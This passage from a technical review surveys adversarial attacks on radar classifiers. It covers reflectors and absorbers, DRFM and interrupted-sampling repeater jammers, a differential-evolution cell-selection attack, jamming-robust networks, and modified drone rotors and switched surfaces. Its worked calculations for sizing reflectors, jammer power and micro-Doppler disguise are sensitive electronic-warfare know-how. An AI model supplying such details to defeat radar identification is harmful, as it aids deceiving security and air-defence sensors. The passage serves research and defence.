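For range profiles, Gao and colleagues credit only the selected-cell attack by Du and colleagues with good prospects of physical realisation, and they add that it ignores the target's attitude. The other three attacks in their table edit the classifier's input directly, as do the attacks on gesture, daily-activity and gait classifiers. Using measured data does not bring an attack closer to physical realisation. The Yak-42 profiles, for example, came from an aircraft in flight, but the attackers changed them after the radar had produced them.

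## Altering the range profile through shape, coatings and reflectors

The simplest way to change a radar echo is to modify the target, for example by adding a reflector or an absorbing coating to an aircraft. These additions need no power and no advance knowledge of the next pulse, so they avoid most of the timing and power problems of a transmitter. However, the attacker has to choose them before the flight and can't change them during it.

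### Weakening, moving or adding a scattering centre

In the formula of Guo and colleagues, a range cell records the magnitude of a sum over its scattering centres. Take a cell with two centres, of amplitude 3 and 2. At a wavelength of 3 cm, three changes would affect it as follows:

| Change | Cell value if the two echoes were in phase | Cell value if they were in opposite phase | Power averaged over all phases |
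|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 | 13 |
| An absorber halves the weaker centre | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| The weaker centre moves 7.5 mm along the line of sight | 1 | 5 | 13 |
| A third centre of amplitude 2 appears, in phase with the stronger one | 7 | 3 | 17 |

Covering a part with absorber doesn't always weaken the return in its range cell. If the part was partly cancelling a stronger neighbour, the return rises, from 1 to 2 in this example. Moving a part by a few millimetres can turn a peak into a gap at one viewing angle, but it does the reverse at others, so the average stays at 13. To change the average profile, the attacker has to weaken a scattering centre, add one, or move one into another cell. At the resolution of the aircraft data, that move can be up to 0.375 m.

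### How much a corner reflector returns

A corner reflector consists of three metal plates at right angles, like the inside corner of a box. A wave that bounces off all three goes back the way it came. Engineers measure its echo as a radar cross-section, the area that would return the same echo if it scattered the power falling on it equally in all directions. The amplitude in the scattering-centre formula is proportional to the square root of this area. For triangular plates that meet along edges of length a, the textbook maximum is

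σ = 4πa⁴ / 3λ²

With 10 cm edges and a wavelength of 3 cm, this gives

σ = 4π × 0.0001 / (3 × 0.0009) ≈ 0.47 m²

or 54 times the area of the reflector's opening. Doubling the edges multiplies the cross-section by 16, to 7.4 m². At the 5.4 cm wavelength of the radar that recorded the three aircraft, the 10 cm reflector would return only 0.14 m².

Rough textbook values for whole targets are 2 m² for a small business jet, 20 m² for a medium airliner and 100 m² for a car. For warships, Li and Chen (2023), in *Electromagnetic Scattering Characteristics and Radar Identification of Sea Corner Reflectors*, give a useful comparison. The DLF-2, a British inflatable decoy, returns 2,000 to 3,000 m² at wavelengths near 3 cm, about as much as a frigate. Dividing these values by the number of 0.375 m cells that each target fills gives the size of reflector that would stand out:

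| Target | Cross-section | Cells | Average per cell | Reflector edge to match an average cell | Reflector edge to match a peak with a tenth of the echo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business jet, 14 m | 2 m² | 38 | 0.05 m² | 6 cm | 8 cm |
| Airliner, 36 m | 20 m² | 97 | 0.2 m² | 8 cm | 14 cm |
| Car, 5 m | 100 m² | 13 | 8 m² | 20 cm | 22 cm |
| Frigate, 130 m | 2,500 m² | 347 | 7 m² | 20 cm | 48 cm |

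These are only order-of-magnitude estimates, since a real target's cross-section can vary a hundredfold with angle and its echo is never spread evenly, but the hardware is still small.

The reflector's position matters more than its size. Suppose the linear classifier gives the airliner a score of 0.2, with b = 0 so that normalisation cannot change the sign. The attacker puts a reflector in a range cell where the aircraft returns almost nothing. If that cell has a weight of −0.5, the label flips once the new peak reaches 0.4 on the scale of the original profile. Such a peak has 16% of the aircraft's energy, which corresponds to a radar cross-section of 3.2 m² and requires a reflector with 16 cm edges. In a cell with a weight of −0.1, the peak would have to reach 2.0, and the reflector would need 36 cm edges.

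### Hiding, imitation and adversarial change

People modify targets for three different purposes, and all of them can end in a wrong label.

**Hiding** makes the echo too weak for the radar to detect the target. Because echo power falls with the fourth power of distance, a tenfold cut in cross-section reduces the detection range to 56% of its original value. A coating that weakened every scattering centre equally would not change the shape of the normalised profile. It would cause more classification errors only by making noise a larger share of the classifier's input. Real coatings and shapes weaken some centres more than others, so they also change the profile's shape, but that change isn't designed to mislead a classifier.

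**Imitation** gives the target or a decoy the features of something else. Li and Chen present a simulation in which a ship and a row of three corner reflectors both appear as a few separate spikes and are hard to tell apart. As the elevation angle went from 30° to 50°, the ship's spikes changed markedly, while the reflectors' changed little. Another study in their review optimised such a decoy array and arrived at 11 reflectors spaced 5 m apart. The study compared the array with a ship by overall echo, range profile and polarisation (the orientation of the wave's electric field), and did not try to fool a particular classifier.

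Reflectors that imitate a ship can still differ from it in detail. For the ship classifier *P-SER*, Wang and colleagues simulated seven ships and three groups of reflectors, one of which was 44 m long, close to the length of the 47 m fishing vessel. When the classification is uncertain between a ship and a reflector group, a second network uses 11 cells around each strong peak to estimate whether an edge, a curved surface or a multiple bounce produced it. This check raised accuracy across all ten classes from 74.5% to 81.4%. It uses the phase of the echo, which an ordinary range profile discards. Guo, Guan and colleagues (2025) showed in simulation and experiment that surfaces whose reflection varies in time can also imitate a profile (*Radar Target HRRP Imitation Based on Nonperiodic Time-Coding Digital Metasurface*).

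**Adversarial change** moves the profile across a particular classifier's decision boundary, and the attacker finds the change using that classifier or a surrogate. Only this is an adversarial perturbation in the strict sense. A practical way to distinguish it from imitation is to show the altered profile to a different classifier of equal accuracy, or to an experienced operator. A good imitation should deceive them too, but an adversarial change may not, because the profile can still look mostly like the real target's.

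### One modification for many angles

An aircraft in flight presents many aspect angles to the radar, so a fixed modification has to work as a universal perturbation, even though the signal it adds changes with the angle. The attacker can again use expectation over transformation, this time adjusting the positions, sizes and orientations of the reflectors and the thickness of any coatings to raise the average loss over all possible angles.

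Part of this change is a shift in range. A reflector on the centreline, 15 m ahead of the aircraft's reference point, moves back in the profile by 15(1 − cos θ) metres as the aircraft turns away from nose-on. It shifts by a whole cell after about 13°, whereas a reflector on a wingtip, 15 m to the side, does so after only 1.4°. Anyone relying on the weight the network gives a particular cell is therefore better off placing the reflector near the centreline, or finding a feature that the network recognises at many positions.

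Because of interference, a reflector added to a strong range cell raises it at some angles and lowers it at others, so a new peak is better placed in a weak cell. To lower a peak over many angles, the attacker has to put absorber on the parts that cause it. The most plausible universal modification is therefore a few reflectors where the target returns little and some absorber on its dominant scattering centres. Such changes could make an aircraft look shorter by weakening the returns from its nose or tail. Making it look longer is harder, although a cavity that delays the wave before returning it could place a peak behind the tail.

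### Evidence from radar images

No one appears to have published an experiment or electromagnetic simulation that optimises a target's shape, coating or reflectors against a range-profile classifier. None of the four attacks that Gao and colleagues list alters the target itself. The nearest evidence comes from SAR images, and all of it is simulated.

In *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022) searched for the best position, strength and type of up to three artificial scattering centres and added their computed responses to MSTAR images of vehicles. One centre fooled eight networks 53.7% of the time on average, two centres 77.1% and three centres 87.2%. The search could also place centres in the vehicle's radar shadow, where, as Lemeire and colleagues point out, there is no radar wave to reflect.

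Lemeire and colleagues modelled the reflectors themselves, and their control experiment is the best available evidence that placement matters. Four optimised reflectors fooled the network in 69.1% of cases, while four at random positions, still covering every direction, did so in only 7.4%. Three optimised reflectors reached 40.7% and eight reached 82.2%. A single reflector reached 99.2% when the viewing angle was known exactly, though only on the images used to place it. Success fell to 47.3% when the angle was uncertain by up to 45°.

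The reflectors in that simulation would be bright on radar. MSTAR images have no absolute scale, so the researchers assumed that a 30 cm reflector would be half as bright as the brightest point of an average vehicle at its brightest angle. Their diagram shows square plates, which return nine times as much power as triangular ones with the same edge length. By the textbook formula, a 30 cm reflector with square plates would have a cross-section of about 310 m² at their wavelength, three times that of a car.

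There has been one comparable test of a coating. In *SAR-AE-SFP*, Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024) divided a three-dimensional vehicle model into thousands of small surfaces, changed how strongly each reflected and scattered the wave, and used a ray-tracing program to produce the image. They estimated the gradient by changing these values slightly and rerunning the program. Their attack was over 30% more effective on convolutional networks than digital attacks were. However, it worked by making the vehicle's surfaces more like the ground around it, which is partly concealment and would not work the same way for an aircraft against empty sky.

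These success rates do not carry over to range profiles, mainly because an image also separates points across the line of sight. At a resolution of 0.3 m, a vehicle 3.5 m wide covers about 12 pixels from side to side, and a reflector shares its one or two pixels with little else. In a range profile, everything at the same distance falls into one cell, so the reflector's echo interferes with all the other echoes in that cell. Attacks on images can also use the ground beside a parked vehicle, which isn't available for an aircraft in flight.

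Li and Chen describe four paths between a radar and an object at sea: one direct, one that bounces off the water on the way out, one that bounces on the way back, and one that bounces both ways. If the water were a perfect mirror, the combined amplitude would vary between zero and four times that of the direct path. With the radar 1° above the horizon and a wavelength of 3 cm, raising a reflector on a ship by 43 cm would change the amplitude from one extreme to the other, and an ordinary swell can raise it that far in seconds. A rough sea reflects less regularly, which weakens the effect.

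A classifier that combines many profiles from one track is harder to fool than one that uses a single image. If a modification succeeds on 69% of looks and the errors spread evenly over nine wrong labels, each wrong label gets fewer than 8% of the votes and the correct label still wins with 31%. The errors may be less even, since Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which the wrong labels for MSTAR vehicles clustered strongly. A universal modification would have to produce the same wrong label from most angles, which is a stricter requirement than any of these image attacks had to meet.

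### What a fixed modification costs

Every passive device works over a limited range of viewing angles. Lemeire and colleagues treat a corner reflector as effective over about 90° of azimuth, so covering the full circle requires at least four. The range is much narrower for flat surfaces. A flat plate 10 cm square has a radar cross-section of 1.4 m² when it directly faces the radar, three times that of the triangular corner reflector, but almost none when tilted by 9°. Reshaping a panel can therefore redirect a strong echo without removing it.

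Absorbers depend on wavelength as well. The classic design puts a thin resistive sheet a quarter of a wavelength in front of the metal. That distance is 7.5 mm for a radar with a 3 cm wavelength and nearly 14 mm for the radar that recorded the aircraft, which has a 5.4 cm wavelength. Magnetic coatings can be thinner, but they are heavy: a 1.5 mm layer with a density of 4 g/cm³ weighs 6 kg per square metre. A reflector on the outside of an aircraft causes drag, and one inside needs a cover that lets radar waves through. Reflectors on a ground vehicle can block sensors or moving parts, and Lemeire and colleagues did not restrict where the reflectors could go to prevent this.

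Adding a reflector also makes the target easier to detect. The 3.2 m² reflector in the airliner example would increase the detection range by only 4%. But on a stealth aircraft with a frontal cross-section of 0.01 m², even the 10 cm reflector would multiply the echo by 48 and the detection range by 2.6. The aircraft would lose most of the protection its low cross-section provides, and without the reflector, the classifier might never have received its echo.

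If the defender retrains the classifier, the attacker can restore the attack only by computing a new arrangement of reflectors and refitting every aircraft that carried the old one. When the radar has recorded the modified target and someone has labelled it correctly, the classifier can learn to recognise the target by its added peaks. Even without such recordings, a defender can train on simulated reflectors. Peng and colleagues did this for one of their image classifiers, and its accuracy against added scattering centres rose by more than 40 percentage points on average.

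## Altering the range profile with a jammer

A jammer can put a peak several metres behind an aircraft's tail, where there is nothing to attach a reflector to, and can change or remove that peak between pulses. *雷达干扰原理*, a Chinese textbook chapter on the principles of radar jamming, divides jamming into suppression, which buries the echo in noise or random pulses until the radar can't detect the target, and deception, which supplies false targets or false measurements. An adversarial signal is a form of deception aimed at the classifier, so the radar still detects and tracks one aircraft but gives it the wrong label.

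### From a stored pulse to a false peak

A repeater jammer records the radar's pulse and sends back altered copies. Modern ones use a digital radio-frequency memory (DRFM), which shifts the incoming signal to a lower frequency, samples it and stores the samples. To transmit, the jammer reads the samples out after a chosen delay and shifts them back up to the radar's frequency. Xing and colleagues write the transmitted signal as

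x[n] = Σᵢ Aᵢ · s[n − τᵢ] · exp(jφᵢ)

where s is the stored pulse and copy i has its own amplitude Aᵢ, delay τᵢ and phase φᵢ. Pulse compression is linear, so it acts on each copy separately. If r[n] is the narrow peak that a single undistorted pulse produces, the compressed signal is

y[n] = Σᵢ Aᵢ · exp(jφᵢ) · r[n − τᵢ]

The delay sets the position of each false peak and the amplitude sets its height. The phase determines how the peak combines with any echo already in that range cell. (By changing φ from pulse to pulse, the same hardware can also produce false micro-Doppler signals.)

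A copy needs very little power because the radar compresses it just as it compresses a real echo. To imitate a reflector with a radar cross-section σ at distance R, the jammer has to radiate

P_J·G_J = P·G·σ / 4πR²

where P and G are the radar's transmitted power and antenna gain, and P_J and G_J are the jammer's. Take a radar that sends 100 kW pulses through an antenna with a gain of 3,000. At 100 km, a false peak as high as that of the 3.2 m² reflector in the airliner example requires about 8 milliwatts. Noise gets no such help from compression. With a pulse of 100 µs and a bandwidth of 320 MHz, noise spread over the same band would need about 32,000 times the power of the copy to reach the same height.

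A transmitter with a fixed output has the right strength relative to the target's echo at only one distance. A repeater that amplifies the incoming pulse by a fixed factor avoids this problem, because the pulse it receives also gets stronger as the radar comes closer.

Delay is harder to deal with, since a repeater can't retransmit a pulse before receiving it. If the electronics take 100 nanoseconds, the earliest false peak appears 15 m behind the jammer. A 36 m airliner seen nose-on, with the jammer in its nose, could add peaks to the rear 21 m of its profile and to the empty cells beyond, but not to the first 15 m.

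If the radar's pulse sweeps steadily upwards in frequency, the jammer can offset the delay by shifting the copy's frequency. The copy's frequency lags behind the direct echo's by the sweep rate multiplied by the delay, which is 320 kHz for the 320 MHz, 100 µs pulse. If the jammer raises the copy's frequency by 320 kHz, the matched filter's output is almost the same as for an undelayed echo, and the peak moves forward by 15 m. Each 10 kHz moves the peak by one range cell. On a pulse that sweeps downwards, the same shift would move the peak 15 m further back.

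### Sending slices of the pulse

A sensitive receiver next to a transmitter picks up mainly that transmitter, and an aircraft has little room to separate the two antennas. Interrupted-sampling repeater jamming solves this by alternating between receiving and transmitting. The jammer records a short slice of the radar pulse, retransmits it once or several times, and then records the next slice. It can therefore start transmitting before a long pulse ends.

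Recording in slices has the same effect as multiplying the pulse by a square wave that switches between one and zero. A square wave is a sum of a constant and regularly spaced frequencies, so the retransmitted signal contains the original pulse plus several frequency-shifted versions of it. On a swept pulse, each frequency shift becomes a shift in distance. The result is a group of false peaks with a spacing of

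d = cT / (2B·T_c)

where T is the pulse length, B the bandwidth and T_c the time from the start of one slice to the start of the next. If slices fill a fraction D of that time, the nth peak on either side of the centre has a height of |sin(πnD)/(πnD)| relative to the central peak.

Suppose the radar pulse is the same and the jammer records for 1 µs, then transmits for 1 µs. The group is centred 150 m behind the jammer and its peaks are 23.4 m apart. The first peak on each side is 64% as high as the central peak, the second vanishes and the third is 21% as high. Sending each slice twice lengthens the cycle and produces a second group 150 m behind the first.

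This method easily fills a display with false targets but is poorly suited to making a particular change to a profile. The jammer can adjust the slice length, the number of repeats and the strength, but the formula then determines the spacing and relative heights. Raising cell 40 without changing cell 41 requires separate control of each copy. Ordinary false-target jamming also operates over longer distances. Xing and colleagues simulate three to six false targets with delays of 1 to 10 µs, which correspond to distances of 150 to 1,500 m. An attack on the airliner's own cells has to place its peaks within 0.24 µs of each other.

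### The proposal by Du and colleagues

Du and colleagues published the main proposal for such an attack in 2022, which they called a "practical deceptive jamming method". They argue that the perturbations in earlier work are too weak and too complex for a jammer to generate. The linear example supports this argument, since an attack on all 256 cells changes each by 0.01 and needs hundreds of copies with the right phases. Their method searches for a few vulnerable range cells, and the jammer puts a pulse of set amplitude into each.

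They find the cells with differential evolution, a search method that needs the classifier's outputs but no gradients. In its standard form, applied to this problem, it works as follows:

1. Generate a population of random candidates. Each is a short list of cells with a pulse amplitude for each cell.
2. For each candidate, pick three others, a, b and c, and combine them as a + F(b − c), where F is a constant such as 0.5.
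3. Take some of the values from this combination and the rest from the existing candidate to make a trial candidate.
4. Add the trial pulses to the profile and run the classifier. If the probability of the correct label falls below what the existing candidate achieved, replace the candidate with the trial.
5. Repeat until the label changes or the limit on classifier runs is reached.

Suppose candidate a puts a pulse of height 0.30 in cell 60, b puts one of 0.50 in cell 120, and c puts one of 0.20 in cell 100. With F = 0.5, the combination a + F(b − c) is a pulse of height 0.45 in cell 70. The search takes smaller steps as the population settles on a good region, because the differences between candidates shrink. This method suits the problem because the cell index is a whole number and has no useful gradient.

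The method is slow, however. A population of 100 over 50 generations requires 5,000 runs of the classifier, which take half a second at 0.1 milliseconds each. In that time, the profile of a turning aircraft may change many times. Du and colleagues therefore add an encoder, a trained network that speeds up the choice of cells. Such a network does the heavy computation during training and needs only one pass for each new profile.

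Gao and colleagues reproduce an example in which the pulses make a classifier label an An-26 as a Cessna. They describe the misleading profiles as high-confidence but don't report how many pulses the attack needs or how often it succeeds.

The test used the measured profiles of the Yak-42, Cessna and An-26. Wan and colleagues were already using these in 2019, so Du and colleagues must have added the pulses to existing recordings. The review gives no sign that the pulses were transmitted, and it describes the field as mainly theoretical, with no reliable way to produce the perturbations physically. The attack therefore belongs with the edited inputs on the scale of evidence, although a jammer could plausibly transmit a perturbation of this form.

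Phase is one of three things that could weaken the attack against a real radar. The jammer can ignore phase only in cells where its pulse is much stronger than the echo. That favours emptier cells, whereas Gao and colleagues prefer the cells the target occupies. A good compromise might be the weak cells between strong scattering centres, or those just beyond the tail.

The method also does not account for aspect angle. The attacker could run the same search on the average loss over many profiles, but this would require stronger pulses or lower the success rate.

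A test of a jamming attack should include a control that puts the same number of pulses, with the same energy, in random cells. Lemeire and colleagues made a similar comparison between optimised and randomly placed reflectors. A few large pulses will confuse some classifiers wherever they land, particularly when there are only three labels, so without this control a high success rate might show only that the jammer was strong.

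### A jammer against radar images

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues attack a classifier of SAR images in *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*. They also use differential evolution, but they search over the settings of a jamming signal instead of over cells. The jammer divides the radar's pulse into segments, gives each a different phase and weights the amplitude with a cosine to reduce unwanted side peaks. The search adjusts the signal's energy, position and coverage area, as well as the segment phases. For every candidate, the researchers add the jamming to the target's echo, form the image and run the classifier.

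On the MSTAR vehicles, the attack had an average success rate of about 90% across six networks, ranging from 71% on a transformer to 99% on a small convolutional network. It succeeded at most 76% of the time on networks other than the one used in the search. Standard attacks that edit the image directly did about as well, so restricting the attack to signals that a jammer can produce reduced its success rate surprisingly little. Of these standard attacks, AutoAttack, a strong combination of several methods, averaged 93%.

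The experiment was a simulation, and the algorithm can reconstruct the echoes from finished images when no recorded echoes are available. The experiment still addresses an objection to Du and colleagues' method, because the perturbation passes through the radar's processing before it reaches the classifier. The same procedure would work for range profiles and would require less computation, since it needs only one pulse compression per candidate. No one appears to have published such a test.

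### Recognition under ordinary jamming

Ordinary jamming, which is not optimised against the classifier, also causes wrong labels. Three recent papers describe networks trained to recognise aircraft despite it. The type of jamming differs between the papers, but it is simulated in all three, even where the aircraft profiles are measured.

Wang and colleagues simulate several narrow-band noise jammers that together affect eight of their radar's 16 frequency bands. The network receives the complex spectrum before the final transform into a profile and learns a weight for each part of it, so that it can suppress the jammed bands. With jamming 100,000 times stronger than the echo, the learned weights raised the accuracy of a residual network from chance to 85.3% and that of a transformer to 87.9%. With the classical solution, a Wiener filter that weights each frequency by the signal's share of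 the total power, the two networks reached 78.3% and 81.7%. For the residual network, the learned weights' lead over the filter grew from 1.5 percentage points at 1,000 times the echo's power to almost 10 at a million times.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) study interrupted sampling in *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming*. Before their classifier runs, the radar sets the strongest samples of the received signal to zero, which removes most of the jamming and part of the echo. The classifier's difficulty comes from the missing echo. Because the pulse sweeps in frequency, regular gaps in time are also regular gaps in frequency, so the final transform adds weaker, shifted copies on both sides of the true profile. When the jammer sends each 1 µs slice once, the nearest copies are 64% as high as the true profile and 23.4 m away from it, close enough to overlap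 the profile of an airliner.

Sun and colleagues measure that damage and pass it to the network. They simulate the echo of a single ideal point, apply the same gaps and compute its profile, which shows where the copies lie and how high they are. Attention layers combine this pattern with the target's profile. The training also includes a contrastive loss, which makes the network's internal representations more similar for profiles of the same aircraft and less similar for profiles of different aircraft.

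*JointHRRP-Net* combines one to four types of jamming in each profile. They include interrupted sampling, rearranged slices of the pulse, slices with altered sweep rates, and the pulse convolved with noise. The network splits the profile into a target part and a jamming part, then identifies both the aircraft and the types of jamming. The accuracies of the three designs compare with the best alternative in each paper as follows:

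| Simulated jamming | Aircraft profiles | Best alternative | Proposed network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in 8 of 16 bands, 100,000 times the echo's power | 6 types, simulated | 81.7% | 87.9% |
| Interrupted sampling, settings used in training | 6 types, simulated | 94.6% | 97.2% |
| Interrupted sampling, settings used in training | 5 types, measured | 95.0% | 97.3% |
| Interrupted sampling, new settings | 6 types, simulated | 74.8% | 84.3% |
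| Interrupted sampling, new settings | 5 types, measured | 81.8% | 89.0% |
| One to four types combined | 12 types, simulated | 86.3% | 94.0% |
| One to four types combined | 3 types, measured | 95.4% | 96.3% |

The rows are not comparable because the targets, jamming strength and preprocessing all differ. The proposed network performs best in every row, though by less than one percentage point on the three measured aircraft. The tests that remove components are more informative. Sun and colleagues' network loses 3.7 points on new settings in both data sets without the jamming pattern, and 4.6 points on the simulated aircraft and 3.1 on the measured ones without the contrastive loss. *JointHRRP-Net* falls from 94.0% to 89.4% without the separation of target and jamming named in its title, but to 83.4% without the layer that relates distant range cells, so the separation is the less important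 of the two.

The simulated jamming in *JointHRRP-Net* may be easier to recognise than a real repeater's, for two reasons. The listed jammer bandwidth is 10 MHz, which gives peaks 15 m wide that look nothing like scattering centres. The researchers also add the jamming profile to a finished target profile. If both profiles are magnitudes at that point, the sum leaves out the interference between the two signals.

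### A jammer that adapts

These results suggest that a defender can counter a simple jammer reasonably well. Jamming with a known structure distorts profiles in a regular way, so a network trained on enough examples can learn to allow for it. In the simulated tests of *JointHRRP-Net*, the network still classified nearly 95% of aircraft correctly when the jamming had up to ten times the target's energy, far more than the adversarial perturbations in the linear examples.

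None of this jamming was designed to fool the network. Sun and colleagues used 20 jamming settings, which combined ten slice lengths between 0.5 and 3.2 µs with two retransmission times, plus one setting without jamming. They trained on 15 of these 21 settings and kept six for the second test. The held-out settings came from the same regular grid and weren't chosen to be difficult, yet errors on the simulated aircraft rose from 2.8% to 15.7%. An adaptive jammer would look for the worst setting for each aircraft, and the worst setting does at least as much damage as the average one.

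A jammer could exploit assumptions in the other two designs. Wang and colleagues' filter relies on eight clean bands. If the jammers spread the same total power over all 16, no clean band remains, and the noise in each jammed band falls by only 3 decibels, which is negligible when it starts about 50 decibels above the echo. The radar's frequency hopping forces the jammers to cover the whole 800 MHz but doesn't prevent this. *JointHRRP-Net* relies on jamming being more regular than an aircraft's profile. A handful of narrow pulses at irregular distances, as Du and colleagues propose, would resemble the aircraft's scattering centres more than any of the four jamming types in its training data do.

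If a radar identifies the type of jamming before choosing a countermeasure, a jammer can also attack that identification step. Xing and colleagues designed perturbations to fool the networks that perform it. Using a convolutional surrogate, they caused errors in recurrent networks 77% of the time and in transformers 53% of the time. If such an error led the radar to treat interrupted sampling as plain noise, it might apply the wrong filter and pass a badly distorted profile to the aircraft classifier. This sequence is plausible, but Xing and colleagues tested only the identification errors.

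An adaptive test would not be difficult to set up. The tester would use differential evolution to choose the slice lengths, delays and strengths, run the complete processing including the suppression step, and score each candidate by the final label. Random settings with the same power would serve as the control. A jammer in service can't search this way because it gets no feedback from the real radar, so the test should also include settings found on a surrogate model. Those settings may transfer poorly to the real radar, which would be an advantage for the defender.

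### What the jammer has to know

A repeater needs less information about the radar's waveform than any other transmitter because it copies whatever arrives. If it covers the right frequencies with enough bandwidth, even an unfamiliar pulse compresses into a sharp peak. The jammer needs more information to move that peak earlier than its own delay would place it. Shifting the copy's frequency works only on a swept pulse whose sweep direction and rate the jammer has measured. On a phase-coded pulse, the shift weakens the peak without moving it usefully. The jammer could instead predict the next pulse and transmit early, but if the radar hops at random between 16 carriers, the prediction will match the carrier only once in 16 pulses on average.

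Timing is easiest when the jammer is on the target. The aircraft's drawings give the distance from the jammer's antenna to the nose and tail, and the projection of that distance onto the line of sight depends only on the aspect angle. A jammer on a separate aircraft needs a measurement of the difference between its range and the target's that is accurate to better than one cell, which is 0.375 m for the radar in the aircraft data. To lower the signal in a cell, it must also meet the much tighter phase tolerance. The separate aircraft is also likely to be outside the radar's main beam. If the radar's antenna is 1,000 times less sensitive in that direction, the jammer needs 8 watts at the same distance instead of the 8 milliwatts in the earlier example.

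The classifier is the attacker's largest unknown. Xing and colleagues call their attack strictly black-box, but they assume that the attacker can transmit and receive signals as the radar does and knows the format of the classifier's input. For a range profile, that format includes the cell depth, the window length, the alignment method and any suppression of jamming. A peak 15 m behind the nose is 40 cells from it at 0.375 m resolution and 80 cells from it at 0.1875 m. If the attacker's surrogate has the wrong resolution, its vulnerable cells may not correspond to anything in the real classifier. Gao and colleagues recommend research on perturbations that work at several resolutions for this reason. An attacker would also need profiles of their own aircraft, which are fairly easy to obtain, and of every other type in the classifier's list, which may belong to other countries.

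## Altering the micro-Doppler signature with moving parts, modulated surfaces and false signals

A micro-Doppler signature records how the phase of an echo changes over time, so anything that affects this phase can alter the signature. An attacker can modify the target's moving parts, fit a surface whose reflection switches on command, or transmit false echoes. If the radar relies on someone else's transmitter, whoever controls it can also alter the signal before it reaches the target.

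### Rotor blades

For a rotor with B identical blades of radius r, turning n times a second and seen from within its plane of rotation, the blade formula gives

highest Doppler shift = 4πnr / λ

spacing between lines = Bn

lines on each side of the body = 4πr / Bλ

The last expression is the first divided by the second, so the rotation rate cancels, and running the rotors faster or slower stretches or squeezes the pattern without changing the number of lines. The Birmingham recordings of White and colleagues fit this well. At a wavelength of 24 cm, a two-bladed rotor with 20 cm blades can produce up to five lines on each side, and the large drones showed three to five. The 6 cm blades of the DJI Mini 2 can produce only one, and none was visible.

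The drone also has to stay in the air. A propeller's thrust is roughly proportional to Bn²r⁴, so shorter blades have to turn much faster. For a hovering drone and a wavelength of 3 cm, some possible changes work out as follows:

| Rotor | Turns per second | Highest shift | Line spacing | Lines on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two 12 cm blades | 100 | 5.0 kHz | 200 Hz | 25 |
| Two 6 cm blades | 400 | 10.1 kHz | 800 Hz | 13 |
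| Two 18 cm blades | 44 | 3.4 kHz | 89 Hz | 38 |
| Three 12 cm blades | 82 | 4.1 kHz | 245 Hz | 17 |
| Two 12 cm blades, one coated with metal | 100 | 5.0 kHz | 100 Hz | 50 |

Halving the blade length also doubles the power needed to hover, which cuts flight time by at least half. The metal coating has almost no penalty. It makes the two blades look different to the radar, so the echo repeats once per turn instead of twice, and new spectral lines appear halfway between the old ones.

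A blade doesn't have to reflect radar along its whole length to produce lift. If a 12 cm blade had metal on its inner half and bare plastic on its outer half, its highest Doppler shift at the normal rotation rate would be about 2.5 kHz, ignoring the plastic's weak echo. This is probably the most practical way to shrink the micro-Doppler pattern, because the thrust stays the same. A guard of conductive mesh could hide the blades altogether if its holes were much smaller than the wavelength. Holes of a few millimetres would work at a wavelength of 3 cm but not at 94 GHz, one of the frequencies Rahman and Robertson used, where the wavelength is 3.2 mm. The guard would also cause drag and add a steady echo at the speed of the body.

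Rotor speed offers less freedom. A quadcopter uses its four rotor speeds to control lift, roll, pitch and yaw, so a steady hover fixes all of them, while six or eight rotors leave some choice. The pilot could make the speed fluctuate. A fluctuation of 5% either way moves the tenth spectral line by 100 Hz, half the distance to its neighbour, but the first by only 10 Hz, so the outer lines would blur together while the inner ones remained distinct. Flying higher helps very little, because the highest Doppler shift falls by only about 5% at 19°, the steepest angle in Rahman and Robertson's drone recordings.

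No published experiment appears to have modified a drone's blades to mislead a classifier. The closest evidence comes from White and colleagues, whose network recognised the large drones much more often than the Mini. Blade length probably explains much of that gap, but the Mini also weighs far less and returns a weaker echo.

### Wheels, tracks and legs

A vehicle has even fewer ways to change its signature, because the range of Doppler shifts from a rolling wheel doesn't depend on the wheel's size. At 10 m/s and a wavelength of 3 cm, the body's echo appears at 667 Hz and the wheels' echoes spread from zero to 1,333 Hz. Larger wheels only make the bolts and spokes come round less often. On a tracked vehicle, the whole upper run of the track moves forward at twice the vehicle's speed, which concentrates its echo near 1,333 Hz. Metal side skirts hide the upper run and could in principle make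 a tank look more like a lorry.

Walkers can change their step length, rhythm and arm swing, and can remove most of the arms' contribution to the signature by carrying a box, but their feet still have to keep up with their body. Each foot stands still for about 60% of the gait cycle, so it has to move at an average of 2.5 times walking speed during the other 40%. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s and the 7 cm wavelength of Yang and Yang's gait radar, the torso produces a Doppler shift of 40 Hz and a swinging foot averages 100 Hz.

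Yang and Yang's networks did clearly worse on walks that were missing from their training data, so ordinary variation in gait can reduce accuracy even when nobody is trying to deceive the radar. To pass as a chosen colleague, an intruder would have to learn a particular walk without seeing the classifier's response. Nobody has published a test of this, or a similar test with vehicles.

### Surfaces that switch their reflection

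A surface can produce a Doppler shift without moving. Suppose it reverses the phase of its reflection and restores it f_s times a second, so that its reflection factor alternates between +1 and −1. This square wave is a sum of sine waves, and multiplying it by an echo with Doppler shift f_D gives the new frequencies:

Γ(t) = (4/π) · [ sin(2πf_s t) + ⅓ sin(2π·3f_s t) + … ]

Γ(t) · exp(j2πf_D t) → lines at f_D ± f_s, f_D ± 3f_s, …

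Each of the two nearest lines carries about 41% of the reflected power, and the original line at f_D disappears. Switching 200 times a second would produce lines 200 Hz on either side of the body's line, where the 12 cm rotor has its first pair. The surface produces the even multiples too only if it spends unequal times in the two states. Stepping the phase steadily through a full cycle, for example in four steps of 90°, moves most of the power to one side, as an approaching object would.

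A small switched patch can imitate a drone's rotors because their echo is faint. For a drone with a total radar cross-section of 0.01 m², the flat-plate formula suggests that a patch 1.5 cm on each side would match the rotors' echo at a wavelength of 3 cm, though the formula is only rough at this size. Such a patch could make a balloon look like a drone and cause false alarms. It could not make a drone look like a bird, because it adds lines to the Doppler spectrum without removing the rotors' own.

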